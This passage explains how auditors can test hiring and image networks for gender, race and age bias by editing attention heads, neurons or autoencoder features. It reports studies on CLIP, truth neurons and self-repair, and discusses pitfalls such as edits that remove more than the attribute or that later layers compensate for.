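Some researchers edit the network's own parts instead of features from an added autoencoder. In image models such as CLIP, each layer has several attention heads, which combine information from different patches of the picture. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that carry information about gender in a version of CLIP with 384 heads, in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. The model's task was to assign 25,416 photographs of people to 42 occupations.

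CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses. The researchers selected four heads whose output resembled CLIP's representations of words for men or women, and replaced each head's output with its average over all the images. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 if the relationship is as strong as possible.

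| Edit | Accuracy | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.30% | 0.381 |
| Four selected heads | 64.72% | 0.362 |
| Four random heads from the same layers | 64.16% | 0.381 |

The overall change was small, but the change for doctors was large. The share of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and editing just one head in the last layer raised it to 26.3%. Accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points because CLIP labelled more nurses as doctors. The edit weakened the link between "woman" and "nurse", which had produced some correct answers as well as many wrong ones.

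The comparison with random heads favors the selected heads. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of selection thresholds and kept the one that reduced bias most without lowering accuracy, using the same images for selection and evaluation. They did not tune the random heads this way. Choosing the heads on half of the images and testing them on the other half would have been fairer, though luck is unlikely to explain the result for doctors.

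The same procedure had almost no effect on age bias. Editing three selected heads lowered Cramér's V from 0.224 to 0.222, and CLIP still recognised only 44.8% of the older security guards, compared with about 90% of the younger ones. Information about age may be spread over many heads, or the selection method may have missed the important ones.

### Single neurons

Newer evidence suggests that some neurons have a clear function, although many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed single neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be worth interpreting. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. They searched the models' weights for neurons that raise or lower the probability of words related to truth, then tested what each neuron did.

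The researchers gave neurons the values they take for a matching statement with the opposite answer. One neuron in Llama-3-8B, and two in each of the other models, accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict, although each model has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

The experiment was about truth, so it doesn't show that sex or race is equally concentrated in a few neurons. But checking single neurons takes little compute, and an auditor could do it before training an autoencoder. A neuron's readable label doesn't show how the neuron affects the decision, since some neurons with truth-related words had no effect on the verdict and others pushed against it.

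### When an edit removes more than the attribute

Editing the layer can close the gap between men's and women's scores even if the network did not use sex. In the earlier surgeon-selection example, nurses lose 0.5 points and sex has no effect, but women score 0.25 points lower on average because 80% of them are nurses, compared with 30% of men. An edit that moves everyone to the midpoint between the two groups makes the average scores equal, so an auditor could wrongly conclude that the network penalised women for their sex.

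This happens with any layer followed only by a linear formula. Removing the direction between two groups' averages in such a layer removes the whole gap in average scores, whatever caused it. If the auditor matches the examples by occupation, the edit leaves the 0.25 gap in place. Karvonen and Marks avoided the problem by comparing CVs that differed only in their signals of race or sex.

Matching the examples helps but may not be enough. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that even in a setup designed to favour it, a probe gave some weight to features other than the intended concept. Elazar and colleagues suggest also giving the correct labels back to the later layers and retraining them. If performance doesn't recover, the edit removed something else too. Word accuracy recovered to 97.3% for the basic parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for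 grammatical roles. An auditor can't use this check in the same way on a hiring model, because restoring information about sex would restore the bias. Measuring whether the edited layer still predicts occupation and experience is a reasonable substitute.

An edit can also reduce one bias and increase another. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) asked Gemma-2-9B to match professions with a sex, a race or a level of education. They then deleted autoencoder features and measured how far the model's answers were from a reference distribution. For sex and race, the reference was equal shares of each group, and for education it was US employment statistics.

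| Features deleted | Education bias | Gender bias | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the most influence on the education answers | +75.5% | −9.7% | −9.4% |
| Those most correlated with education levels | −31% | −4% | +3% |

After the first edit, the model gave "Bachelor's degree" for almost every job, including those that usually require more or less education. The deleted features seem to have encoded useful information about professions. Another edit, which targeted race, reduced race bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters.

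These are percentage changes in a divergence, so a large percentage can reflect a small absolute change. Still, an auditor who had measured only gender and race would have judged the first edit a success. After any edit, it makes sense to remeasure the disparity for every protected attribute and job type, and to check that the model still distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones.

### When an edit changes nothing

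If an edit doesn't change the decisions, the network may not use the attribute, or another part of the network may have compensated for the edit. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour across several models, although the compensation was incomplete and noisy.

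Ahmad and colleagues think that much of this is not really a backup. In their experiments, many later neurons always push against the main signal, even in the unedited model. When the main signal weakens, so does the opposition, which looks as if a reserve had switched on. They changed the main neurons gradually and found that the response of the later parts followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = a + \gamma\lambda,$$

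where $E$ is a later part's contribution to the verdict, $\lambda$ is the dose on the scale from +1 to −1, $a$ is a constant and $\gamma$ is the strength of the connection. A part that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then jump. Of the 81 parts they tested, 68 responded measurably to the main neurons, and 52 of those opposed them.

The two explanations have different consequences for an audit. Suppose one neuron lowers women's scores by 0.30, and a later neuron responds to it by adding 0.10. Women lose 0.20 in total, and neutralising the first neuron raises their scores by 0.20. The edit understates the neuron's direct effect but correctly measures its overall effect on applicants. With a true backup, a second route would impose the penalty as soon as the first one stopped. The edit would then leave scores unchanged, and the auditor would wrongly clear the network.

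The recruitment network could have such a backup. Neutralising the units that encode sex from the photograph might change little if the biography supplies the same information. Editing the 40-unit layer should address both sources, because they have already merged there. The auditor should then train a new probe, preferably nonlinear, on the edited layer. If the probe can still predict sex, the edit was incomplete, and unchanged decisions are only weak evidence that the network doesn't use sex.

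Testing the edit on a network with a known bias also helps. Removing sex from the 40-unit layer of FairCVtest's Biased network should raise the selection ratio from 0.37 to near the Neutral network's 0.93. If it doesn't, an unchanged shortlist after the same edit to a real employer's network is no evidence that the network ignores sex.
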